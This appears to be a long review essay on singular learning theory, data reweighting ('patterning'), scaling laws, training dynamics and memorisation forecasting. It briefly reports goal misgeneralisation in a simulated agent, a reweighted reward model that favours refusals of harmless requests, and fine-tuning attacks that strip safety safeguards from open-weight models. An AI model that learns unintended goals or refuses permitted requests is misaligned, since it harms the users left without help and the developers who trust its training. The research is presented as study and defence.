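Watanabe's formula applies to a learner that predicts data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends it to an agent that learns from rewards. The paper replaces the loss with regret, the difference between the best possible average reward and what the agent earns, and counts episodes of experience instead of examples. The proof requires that no episode can earn more than the best policy would earn on average from the same starting position. This holds, for example, if actions have predictable effects and the network can represent the best policy.

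They tested the theory with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. In 40 per cent of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. A network with 15 convolutional layers controlled the mouse. In most runs at this setting, the mouse's behaviour went through three stages. First, it moved up or left at random. Then it headed for the corner and picked up the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese.

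Regret fell sharply at each transition and the estimated coefficient rose. Over 25 runs, the estimate averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Within the third stage, the estimate gradually fell while the behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as training moving to simpler weights for the same policy. Under some other settings, the network skipped the second stage.

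A mouse in the second stage looks competent whenever the cheese is in the corner, but fails when it is below or to the right. In the theory, the ideal learner prefers a simpler policy to one with lower regret if the simpler policy's coefficient is lower by more than (n/log n) times the difference in regret, where n is the number of episodes. After a million episodes, n/log n is about 72,000. If the estimates are accurate, the ideal learner would then keep the corner-seeking policy as long as its regret was less than about 0.003 higher than that of the cheese-seeking one. Elliott and colleagues suggest that this could explain goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matched the intended one only during training. They tested predictions about whether regret and the coefficient would rise or fall, but not about the training step at which a transition would occur.

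### Susceptibilities

To influence which solution a network learns, a developer needs to know how the training data affect its learning coefficient or another measure of its internal structure. Any such measure is an observable, written φ. One observable is the rise in loss when the weights of one attention head vary and all other weights stay frozen.

The susceptibility of φ to a training example x is

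χₓ = −Cov(φ, ℓₓ − L)

where ℓₓ is the loss on that example, L is the average loss, and Cov is the covariance over the weights that the sampler visits. Up to a constant factor, this is the rate at which the average of φ changes as the training data shift towards x.

Suppose the sampler visits two settings equally often. In one, φ is 0.1 and the loss on x is 0.2 above average. In the other, φ is 0.3 and the loss on x is 0.2 below average. The covariance is −0.02, so the susceptibility is 0.02. The second setting does better on x, so giving x more weight in training makes that setting more probable and raises the average of φ. The sampler can therefore measure the effect of a small change in the data without retraining.

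### Patterning

Wang and Murfet's method, which they call patterning, begins with a network already trained on the original data. A developer samples weights around it and calculates the susceptibilities of all the chosen observables to all the chosen examples. These form a matrix χ with one row per observable and one column per example. A small change in the weights given to the examples, dh, should then change the observables by

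dμ = χ dh

The developer chooses the change in the observables, dμ, and solves for the data:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse. If several changes to the data would reach the target, it selects the smallest, measured by the sum of squares. The developer then trains a new network on the changed data.

For example, a developer might want the coefficient of a good solution to fall by 1 and that of a bad solution to rise by 1.

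| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the good solution's coefficient | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect on the bad solution's coefficient | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Calculated change in weight | −½ | +½ | 0 |

Giving less weight to the first example makes the good solution simpler, and giving more weight to the second makes the bad one more complex. The third affects both solutions equally, so its weight stays the same.

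Reweighting the data cannot change an observable that no available example affects. If the examples affect it only very weakly, the calculated change in the data is very large. For example, moving an observable by 1 takes 0.5 units of change when the coupling is 2, but 100 units when the coupling is 0.01. The calculation also amplifies errors in measuring a weak coupling.

### Strengthening and suppressing a circuit

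The first experiment in *Patterning* used a small language model with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each. The experiment targeted the model's induction circuit, a group of heads that continues a phrase repeated from earlier in the text. Earlier work had linked this circuit to the second principal component of the susceptibility matrix, the second-strongest pattern in it. Targeting this pattern makes the calculation simple, because the required change in the data is the matching pattern across tokens.

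Wang and Murfet scored each token in a large part of the training data by this pattern, then multiplied the loss on the highest-scoring tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with 1 as the control. They trained four new models for each multiplier. With a multiplier of 0, the models formed almost no induction heads. With multipliers of 2 and 4, the heads formed earlier and became stronger. The control models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while the models with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

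Suppressing the circuit also altered how the heads responded to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets. All three interventions made the loss on the original data higher than in the control, and suppression raised it most. The experiment did not compare the method with an obvious alternative, a simple rule that removes repeated phrases from the text. It therefore shows that susceptibilities can identify the tokens a circuit depends on, but not that a developer needs susceptibilities to find them.

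Wang and Murfet ran two further tests using changes to the data that they designed by hand. They drew maps that place tokens close together if the 16 attention heads have similar susceptibilities to them. In the original model's map, long runs of spaces formed a separate strip, which they call a fin. When they replaced these runs with single spaces or line breaks and trained a new model, the fin broke up. In another dataset, they turned about half of the closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50, and a new fin appeared in the model trained on it. That model's loss on the original data was almost unchanged. These tests confirm that changes in data can remove or create internal structure, but they don't test the calculation of which data to train on.

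### Choosing between two algorithms

A harder experiment tested whether patterning could determine which of two rules a network learns. The network classifies strings of up to 40 opening and closing brackets as correctly or incorrectly nested. The training data contain no incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network can therefore classify every training example correctly by learning either the nesting rule or a simpler counting rule, which accepts any string with equal numbers of each. Researchers determine which rule the network learned by testing it on the missing strings, which only the counting rule accepts.

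Wang and Murfet took 30 networks that another group had trained on this task and measured their susceptibilities to 1,024 strings. They compared the three networks closest to the nesting rule with the three closest to the counting rule, and found two kinds of string that affected the two groups differently. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and tend to have more closing than opening brackets for much of their length. Both rules reject both kinds, so adding them to the training data gives the network no direct information about which rule is right.

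They generated thousands of new strings of each kind, replaced some of the other incorrect strings with them, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset. A score of 1 on the missing strings means a network follows the nesting rule, and 0 means it follows the counting rule.

| Training data | Change in the nesting rule's coefficient | Change in the counting rule's coefficient | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
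| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Large rise | Almost none | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Large fall | Smaller fall | 0.497 |

In the first changed dataset, the nesting rule was the unwanted solution. Raising its coefficient led all 100 networks to learn the counting rule instead. The theory predicts this for two solutions with the same training loss.

The second dataset had the intended effect, but not in the way Wang and Murfet planned. They chose its strings to raise the counting rule's coefficient, but both rules' coefficients fell, and the nesting rule's fell further. They suggest that the changes were too large for a calculation that assumes very small ones. The effect was also much less complete. Patterning gave full control only with the first dataset, which favored the rule most networks already learned. With the second, the average score was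 0.497, so networks were far from certain to learn the intended rule.

The comparison with the original data shows that the new strings mattered. A control with the same number of incorrect strings added at random would have shown how much the effect depended on which strings were added. The researchers also started with trained examples of both solutions and a test that could distinguish them, while a developer worried about a hidden tendency to deceive might have neither. Wang and Murfet describe the uses in AI safety as prospective and accept that deciding which structure to aim for is itself a problem.

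### A reward model with nine billion weights

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), from the organisation Resolution, is the largest test of the method. It applied the method to a reward model, the network that scores answers in RLHF. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers. The bias begins in the data. In open preference datasets, people choose the longer answer 56 to 63 per cent of the time, and training strengthens the bias.

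The researchers used RM-Bench, a test that presents right and wrong answers in plainer and richer styles. The right answer has the richer style on the Easy part and the plainer style on the Hard part, so a model that judges by style does well on Easy and badly on Hard. Their observables were the losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts, and they aimed to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on the other two. They calculated a weight for each of 74,508 preference pairs and trained Google's language model Gemma 2 9B on the reweighted pairs. About 5 per cent of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

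Over five runs, accuracy on the Hard part rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Accuracy on the Easy part fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy on a separate test, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points. A reweighting based on length alone did far worse, overshooting the target and lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2 by more.

Patterning had a severe side effect. Easy accuracy fell by 44 points on harmless requests that a model should answer, because the new reward model often scored refusals higher than answers. The researchers looked for a cause in the weights assigned to the training data and found 2,112 pairs in which people had preferred a much longer answer to a short refusal. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, against 0.97 for the whole dataset. When the researchers reset them to 1 and retrained,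 the fall shrank to 13 points and the gain on the Hard part remained. A more detailed target, with 15 observables, avoided most of the damage without resetting these weights, but it gained less on the Hard part (10.2 points) and lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

Being able to trace a fault to particular training examples is an advantage over an unexplained correction. But on this problem, a correction after training did about as well as a calculated change in the data. SteerRM, a method that suppresses formatting features in a finished reward model, gained 10.3 points in its main test and 13.2 in another, on different models and with no retraining.

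The weights also worked for other models in the same family. Without being recalculated, they raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture, the gain was only 2.8 points.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and that they looked at RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. The calculated changes in loss were about as large as the losses themselves, far beyond the range where the formula should be accurate, so they rely on the formula only for the direction of the change. They also note that a good estimate of χ can still give a poor estimate of its pseudo-inverse. Because the observables were benchmark losses, the experiment didn't test whether patterning can produce a chosen internal structure in a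 large model.

### Gradient descent and the Bayesian learner

The theory describes a learner that assigns probability to every region of weights. Gradient descent follows one path from a random start, and can't jump to a distant region just because that region has higher probability. The theory's n, the number of samples, also has no exact counterpart in ordinary training. Elliott and colleagues use the number of episodes seen so far as n, and call the precise relation between the posterior and gradient descent an open problem.

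Wang and Murfet reply that some theoretical and experimental evidence supports the correspondence, though it remains a hypothesis. They count their own results as further evidence, since changes designed for the posterior had the predicted effects on networks trained by gradient descent. The bracket experiment supports part of this reply, but two datasets for one small task are weak evidence for a general principle. In both changed datasets, the rule whose measured coefficient fell relative to the other's became more common. The failure in the second dataset occurred at an earlier step, because the coefficient changes predicted from the susceptibilities were wrong.

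Sudden changes in training are limited evidence for singular learning theory, because other theories predict them too. The two-weight network also learns abruptly, although its data never change and no posterior is involved. The rise in the coefficient at each transition is more specific to the theory, but other explanations would probably also predict a rise when a network begins to use more of its weights.

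### What the sampler measures

The estimates also depend on how researchers set the sampler. With the spring included, a direction of curvature S contributes

½ × nβS / (nβS + γ)

Wang and Murfet used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for their language model. With these settings, a direction with curvature 1,000 contributes 0.495 to the estimate, one with curvature 10 contributes 0.25, and one with curvature 1 contributes only 0.045. If γ were 30, the direction with curvature 1 would contribute 0.25. Estimates made with the same settings can therefore be compared with each other, but their absolute size means little.

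Choosing the temperature involves a trade-off. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a larger nβ reduces systematic error but makes the estimates noisier, while too small a value can let the weights move to a different solution. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports tuning the sampler for numerical stability, with step sizes that differed by a factor of 300 between experiments.

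Researchers can check estimates of the learning coefficient on deep linear networks, because mathematicians can calculate the true values. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested samplers on such networks with up to about 100 million weights. On networks with 10 million weights, samplers that adapt their step size to each weight gave the most accurate estimates. These results support the method for deep linear networks, but not for language models, whose true coefficients are unknown.

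Researchers have made estimates for much larger models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses an adaptive sampler on transformers, and Wang and Murfet cite it to show that measurement is feasible with billions of weights. It is less clear whether the estimates mean the same thing at that size. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) examined Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the spring was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate depended almost entirely on the spring rather than the model.

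Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the sampling to a region where the predictions stay nearly the same. In that region, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate, and the next term added only about 0.03 per cent at a typical setting. The special geometry of singular models contributed very little, perhaps partly because any smooth loss looks more like a parabola closer to its minimum.

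They also compared the estimates with the parts of the model that complete brackets, which they had identified separately by changing or removing the outputs of attention heads and other components. Ranking all 144 components by coefficient correlated at 0.64 with ranking them by how much removing each one changed the predictions. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. The standard sampler may still detect something useful when it strays, because its estimates followed the model's growing ability to track the distance to the last open bracket, which none of the more careful local measures did.

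Another obstacle is the amount of computation required. For the induction circuit, measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the 3-million-weight model. Wang and Murfet argue that this ratio should fall as models grow, because the computation needed to measure a fixed set of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights, while the computation needed to train a model on the best amount of data grows with the square of that number. The argument doesn't help if a developer has to measure a large share of the training data, which also grows with the model. For that case, Wang and Murfet suggest training a second network to predict susceptibilities. For the reward model, the measurements took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 processors, and each target then required a full retraining.

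## What can be forecast by watching a network train

Researchers can sometimes forecast a training run without a theory of what drives it, by measuring earlier runs and extending the pattern. They save checkpoints (copies of the weights during training), repeat runs with different random seeds, and train families of models that differ mainly in size. These forecasts work best for the average loss and less well for benchmark scores. Researchers often know in what order a network will learn things, but not when. They cannot yet predict which passages a large model will memorise, or which of several possible mechanisms a particular run will produce.

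### Extrapolating the loss

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 language models in 2022 to plan a larger one called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from a published chart and refitted the law. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, which give these predictions:

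| Weights | Training tokens | Loss from finite size | Loss from finite data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The last row, which is the size of Chinchilla, is an extrapolation, because the original experiments went up to about 16 billion weights and 500 billion tokens. The model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 8 per cent at a loss of 2.53 and about 14 per cent at a loss of 1.97.

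Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law because the original coefficients did not match the data. The program that fitted them had stopped too early. The original coefficients give a predicted loss of 1.92 for the largest model instead of 1.97, a difference of under 3 per cent. But the two fits would lead a developer to train very different models, because the original coefficients imply that the best use of a computing budget is about 70 tokens per weight, while the corrected ones imply about 20.

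The law also assumes that the benefit of more data does not depend on the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it does, and that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the law allows. They added one exponent, k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla law. They fitted both laws to smaller runs and predicted the loss of larger ones, using 404 existing runs known as Farseer and 134 of their own at Meta. The average errors, as a percentage of the loss, were:

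| Runs | What was larger | Chinchilla law | New law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Model | 1.48 | 0.47 |
| Farseer | Dataset | 1.98 | 0.88 |
| Farseer | Both | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| Meta | Model | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Meta | Dataset | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Meta | Both | 5.17 | 0.70 |

The most impressive improvement, from 5.17 to 0.70 per cent, comes from only three large runs. The new law was hardly better than the old one on the seven large runs in the Farseer comparison.

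At a loss of 2, an error of 5 per cent is 0.1. That is nearly two-thirds of the predicted improvement from the 10-billion-weight model to the 70-billion-weight one, which takes 49 times as much compute to train.

### Why researchers still have to fit the exponents

The exponents α and β determine how much a larger run will reduce the loss. Simon and colleagues list several possible explanations for their values, including the number of dimensions along which the data vary and power laws already present in the tasks. The architecture and optimiser may matter too. The researchers conclude that no existing framework reliably predicts the exponents in advance across realistic settings.

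The closest attempt for language is by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They derive the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text. The first is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens as the distance between them, n, grows. Suppose it weakens as n^(−c). In a sample of P tokens, random noise hides any link weaker than about 1/√P, so a network can detect links only up to the distance

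n* = P^(1/2c)

The second property is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the reader sees more of the preceding text. Suppose the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as n^(−g). If the network makes good use of everything up to distance n*, its avoidable loss falls as

P^(−g/2c)

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured g = 0.325 and c = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. Ten times as much text should therefore cut the avoidable loss by about 35 per cent for the stories and 28 per cent for the articles. Small transformers trained from scratch on each collection matched these predictions over most of the range tested.

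This derivation still requires training runs, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimate g from the losses of trained networks. Counting every possible context would take far too much text. Their tests covered links between tokens only a few tens of positions apart, while current models can read more than 100,000 tokens at once. They expect the derivation to fail for shallow networks, which are slow to learn how to use the context. It covers only the exponent for data, not the one for model size.

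Measured scaling exponents also vary. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the Chinchilla law to 117 models trained on computer code and found exponents of 0.49 for model size and 0.30 for data, compared with 0.35 and 0.37 in the refitted law for text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the data exponent separately for each model size and got values mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) concludes that theoretical derivations probably cannot explain all of this variation, and that nobody seems to have derived the scaling law for compute yet.

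### From loss to benchmark scores

Developers care more about what a model can do than about its loss. They usually measure this by the model's accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy directly from training compute. It reports that the negative logarithm of accuracy follows a power law in compute if the number of training tokens per weight stays the same. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute halves the negative logarithm, a model family that starts at 25 per cent accuracy will reach 50 per cent and then 71 per cent.

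*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) first predicts a model's loss on several kinds of text, then predicts its accuracy from those losses. It reports low errors for the second step on 14 popular benchmarks. Every checkpoint of a training run provides another pair of loss and accuracy, so data for that step are easy to collect.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. These findings are compatible with the more successful studies, because Lourie and colleagues tested one simple kind of law across many set-ups, while a laboratory can fit a more flexible law to its own series of models. But they mean that a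 good fit to one series is weak evidence about a model trained differently.

A more flexible method can follow trends that no simple formula fits. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict another model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard S-shaped law, and it also worked for model families it had not been trained on. A developer could use these forecasts to plan a run but would learn little from them about why a score rises or stalls, so they are close to the opaque success that Biderman and colleagues warn about.

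Some of the forecasting error comes from noise in the benchmarks. *Signal and Noise* (2025) predicted the scores of OLMo 2 13B, an open language model, on 30 tasks, and found larger errors on tasks where the score fluctuated more between the last few checkpoints. If a score moves between 60 and 64 per cent at the end of training, even a perfect forecast of the trend could miss the final score by about 2 points.

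On a hard benchmark, the smaller models may all score zero, which leaves no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the models hints of varying strength, fits accuracy as a function of compute and hint strength, and then predicts how accurate larger models will be without hints.

Even an exact forecast of accuracy would not show which questions a model will get wrong.

### The order in which networks learn

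Some internal changes happen at recognisable stages of training. The best-studied example is the formation of induction heads, which Wang and Murfet strengthened and suppressed in a small model. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and makes "Dalloway" more probable. According to Biderman and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads form abruptly, early in training, at the same time as models become much better at learning from examples in their prompt.

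In some later experiments, however, the ability to learn from the prompt appeared early in training and then disappeared. Models also rely less on induction heads for a task as they store it in their weights. A developer who tested an early checkpoint could therefore be wrong to assume that its abilities would last.

Networks also tend to learn simple statistics before complex ones. Biderman and colleagues describe experiments by Refinetti and colleagues (2023) in which networks first used differences between class averages, then the way pairs of input features vary together, and later more complicated relationships. A network classifying pictures, for example, might first separate two classes by their average brightness at each point, and later by which points tend to be bright together.

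Belrose and colleagues (2024) found the same progression on real data. They tested networks on artificial examples that matched the real data only in the simpler statistics. The loss on these examples first fell as the networks learned those statistics, then rose as they began to rely on patterns that the artificial examples lacked.

Language models go through similar stages. Michaelov and colleagues (2025) found that a model's early predictions follow the overall frequencies of words, but soon follow those of word pairs, then of groups of three. After "the United States of", a model that uses only the last word might predict "the", while one that uses the last two can predict "America". Biderman and colleagues report that this pattern holds across model sizes and architectures. It resembles the exact ordering in deep linear networks, though nobody can calculate the timing in advance for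 language models.

Researchers often recognise such an order of learning only after seeing it. When OpenFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained from scratch, its early predictions looked like flattened versions of its final ones, as if it were learning one spatial dimension at a time. Biderman and colleagues list as an open problem whether existing theories of simplicity could have predicted this.

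### Sudden learning behind a smooth loss

A language model's average loss can hide abrupt learning, as in the solvable quadratic networks. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 1,000 and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 2. The average loss then falls by only 0.002. A scaling law with an error of 2 per cent at a loss of 2 is off by 0.04, twenty times that drop, so it could be accurate by current standards without revealing the skill.

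Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to find such changes. It divides the loss in two ways. It follows each example separately, and it divides each change in an example's loss among different directions in which the weights moved:

change in loss on x ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss on x) × (distance moved)

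A further term corrects for curvature. Splitting the change in loss by direction can reveal changes that even a single example's loss curve hides. If movement in one direction lowers the loss on an example by 0.3 and movement in another raises it by 0.3, the curve stays flat although the network has changed in two ways that affect the example.

Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions in which the loss curved most sharply at successive checkpoints, leaving out any along which the average loss rose over the run. They then grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways at similar times.

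The first test of POLCA used a network with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. To find the tens digit of 347 + 285, the network has to carry a 1 from the units. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position (units, tens and so on) but not by whether they needed a carry. Digits that needed a carry made up at most 51.4 per cent of any group, compared with 97.3 per cent when POLCA was used. The average loss flattened after about 1,000 steps, but 35.5 per cent of the POLCA groups improved suddenly after that point. None of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

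Comparing only the best groups favours POLCA, because it forms new groups for every direction and so has more chances to find a nearly pure one. But its second direction alone produced a group in which 90 per cent of the digits involved a carry, which is unlikely to have happened by chance.

In a second test, on a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, the groups often matched points of grammar. One group contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The researchers chose the final labels partly by hand, so these results are harder to judge than the arithmetic ones.

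POLCA finds sudden learning only after it has happened, because choosing which directions to keep requires the loss at the end of the run. The researchers also measured the arithmetic model every 20 steps, which would take a great deal of computation for a large model. They suggest that directions that take less computation to find may work almost as well.

### Forecasting what a model will memorise

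Researchers have gone furthest in stating and then testing predictions about memorisation. A language model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce it word for word. Memorisation matters for reliability when the passage contains private data.

The main evidence comes from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released many checkpoints and the exact order of the training data. Biderman and colleagues report that, before their experiments, they predicted models would be more likely to memorise text seen later in training, because less training would follow that could overwrite it. In their first results, however, the order of the data seemed to make no difference to memorisation.

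Lesci and colleagues in 2024, and Kuditipudi and colleagues in 2026, tested the question again with better methods and found that order does matter, as originally predicted. The first test had evidently missed a real effect. Other null results could be misleading in the same way, since a forecast can fail because the theory is wrong or because the measurement is too crude.

In controlled experiments, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that a model has to see a passage repeatedly to memorise it. When a model appears to have memorised something after seeing it once, it has often reconstructed a standard template or a common pattern. Consistent with this, attempts to tell from the Pythia models' outputs whether they had trained on a given passage were barely more accurate than guessing.

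Repetition and recency are not enough to forecast what a model will memorise. Models seem to absorb text most readily about 10 to 20 per cent of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that. Biderman and colleagues suggest that very early models may not know enough language to store a passage exactly. Text absorbed at this stage may not last, because models gradually forget earlier data unless they see it again. If a model absorbed 10 per cent of early passages and 6 per cent of late ones, then forgot four-fifths of the passages it had absorbed early, it would retain 2 per cent of the early passages and 6 per cent of the late ones. But Biderman and colleagues also cite evidence that later checkpoints memorise more readily, which is hard to reconcile with an early peak. No theory yet combines capacity, knowledge of language and competition from other data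 into one prediction.

The hardest version of the problem is to predict which passages a large model will memorise, given the full dataset in a fixed order, without training that model to the end. Biderman and colleagues tried to do this in 2023 using smaller models and early checkpoints of the large one. The checkpoints predicted memorisation better than the smaller models did, but the researchers judged the method insufficient, and the problem remains open.

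Predicting which passages a model will memorise is much harder than predicting how many. A developer might correctly forecast that a model will memorise 20 of 1,000 private records and still not know which 20 to remove. A method that identified 18 of them would look accurate, but the finished model could still reveal the other two.

### Runs that differ only in their random seed

A forecast for a type of model may not hold for every model of that type, because the random seed changes the initial weights and the order of the data. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues (2024) on runs near the point where an ability first emerges. Runs that differed only in their seeds fell into separate clusters, and each cluster handled unfamiliar inputs differently. Li and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models and found that differences in behaviour on unfamiliar inputs were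 associated with differences in attention patterns.

The bracket networks from the patterning experiments also differed in this way, and a developer could not have told them apart by testing them only on strings like those in the training data.

Some properties of a network vary more between seeds than others. In one study of circuits across checkpoints and model sizes, the general mechanisms stayed the same while the individual neurons involved changed considerably. Itzhak and colleagues found that the seed made little difference to cognitive biases, though they varied it only during fine-tuning. A forecast about a general mechanism is therefore more likely to hold than one about a particular neuron, but near a threshold even the mechanism may differ between seeds.

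An average over seeds can also mislead. If half the runs learn a rule perfectly and the other half never learn it, the average score is 50 per cent, which describes none of them. Laboratories can repeat small runs many times but usually train their largest model only once, so they need to know the probability of each outcome. Rare outcomes are easy to miss. If one run in 20 produces a dangerous mechanism, there is about a 60 per cent chance that ten test runs will all miss it. A developer would need 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

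### Forecasting bias and refusals

Biderman and colleagues point to early work on forecasting memorisation and social bias from smaller models. They describe extending the success of scaling laws to bias and safety as an open challenge.

Many safety behaviours are hard to forecast from pretrained checkpoints because they appear only after fine-tuning. A pretrained checkpoint has usually had no training in refusing dangerous requests, so its refusals are weak evidence of how the finished model will behave. One of the biases that Itzhak and colleagues measured also barely appeared before fine-tuning. A developer could fine-tune a copy of each checkpoint in the same way and test the copies, but would then be forecasting the result of two stages of training instead of one.

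Rare failures are harder to forecast than average loss. If a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 100,000, a developer would need about a million test requests to see ten such answers, and would have to repeat the test at every checkpoint to find a trend. Small models may also lack a dangerous ability altogether, so that their scores stay at zero, as they do on a hard benchmark.

### Why observation can't establish cause

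As a network trains, its loss falls, its weights grow, the learning rate follows its schedule and new circuits form. Any two quantities that rise over a run will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. Saving more checkpoints doesn't solve this, because they all come from the same run.

Researchers once hoped that neurons responding to only one class of picture would explain how image networks recognise things, since the neurons' meaning seemed obvious. As Biderman and colleagues recount, later experiments showed that this selectivity made networks perform worse, and further work found that it was left over from an early stage of training. Someone who had only watched these neurons form as accuracy rose could easily have concluded that they caused the improvement.

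Training networks from many seeds gives better evidence, because researchers can compare them at the same training step. If the networks with a certain attention pattern are also the ones that apply a certain rule, the amount of training cannot explain the link. But a third factor, such as a feature of the initial weights, might still cause both.

A correlation may be enough for a forecast, but to redirect a training run, a developer needs to know what would happen if the attention pattern never formed. The only way to find out is to prevent it from forming in some runs, keep everything else as similar as possible, and compare the results.

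## Experiments that build a property in during training

Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment of this kind on grammar. According to Biderman and colleagues, Chen's team had noticed that syntactic structure appears suddenly inside a language model, and that the model's grammatical ability then jumps. To test whether the structure caused the jump, they changed when the structure appeared, and the timing of the jump shifted with it. If the amount of training alone had caused the jump, it would have come at the usual step. Changing when one structure appears may disturb others too, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out other causes.

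Qin and colleagues (2024) changed the data instead. They found that the mix of simpler and more complex sentences in the training text determined whether models learned a rule based on sentence structure or a surface shortcut. Verb agreement illustrates the difference. In "the keys are here", a model can produce "are" by matching the verb to the subject or to the nearest noun, since "keys" is both. In "the keys to the cabinet are here", only matching the subject gives "are". A model trained only on short sentences like the first could fit its data with either rule.

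Biderman and colleagues also cite several experiments in which models could combine concepts systematically only if the training data showed those concepts in varied contexts. A developer may therefore be able to change how a model generalises by changing the variety of its training examples, without correcting its answers. While grammar is harmless and easy to test, other researchers have tried to build in properties that matter for safety, including ignorance of dangerous subjects.

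### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model continues to lack knowledge of a subject omitted from its pretraining data. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, mostly web text. For some of the models, they removed documents related to biological weapons from the data.

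The filter had two stages, to save computation. First, a language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and the roughly 91 per cent of pretraining documents that contained too few of these terms were not checked further. A small classifier then judged the rest. The two stages together used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the list, or 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. The control model had the same architecture and was trained on the same number of tokens, from unfiltered data.

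The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that uses fairly harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46 per cent, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. They showed no clear loss on general benchmarks.

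The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a correction after training that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text while leaving other text alone. Circuit breaking did slightly better on these tests when the model could see all the options. Filtering did better when the researchers tried to undo the safeguards.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on 305 million tokens of the biology that filtering had removed, over about 10,000 steps. Other groups had usually broken earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this attack better than the circuit-breaking models, by more than a factor of ten according to the paper. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not rise. Filtering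 therefore avoided the loss of safeguards that Qi and colleagues had found after harmless fine-tuning.

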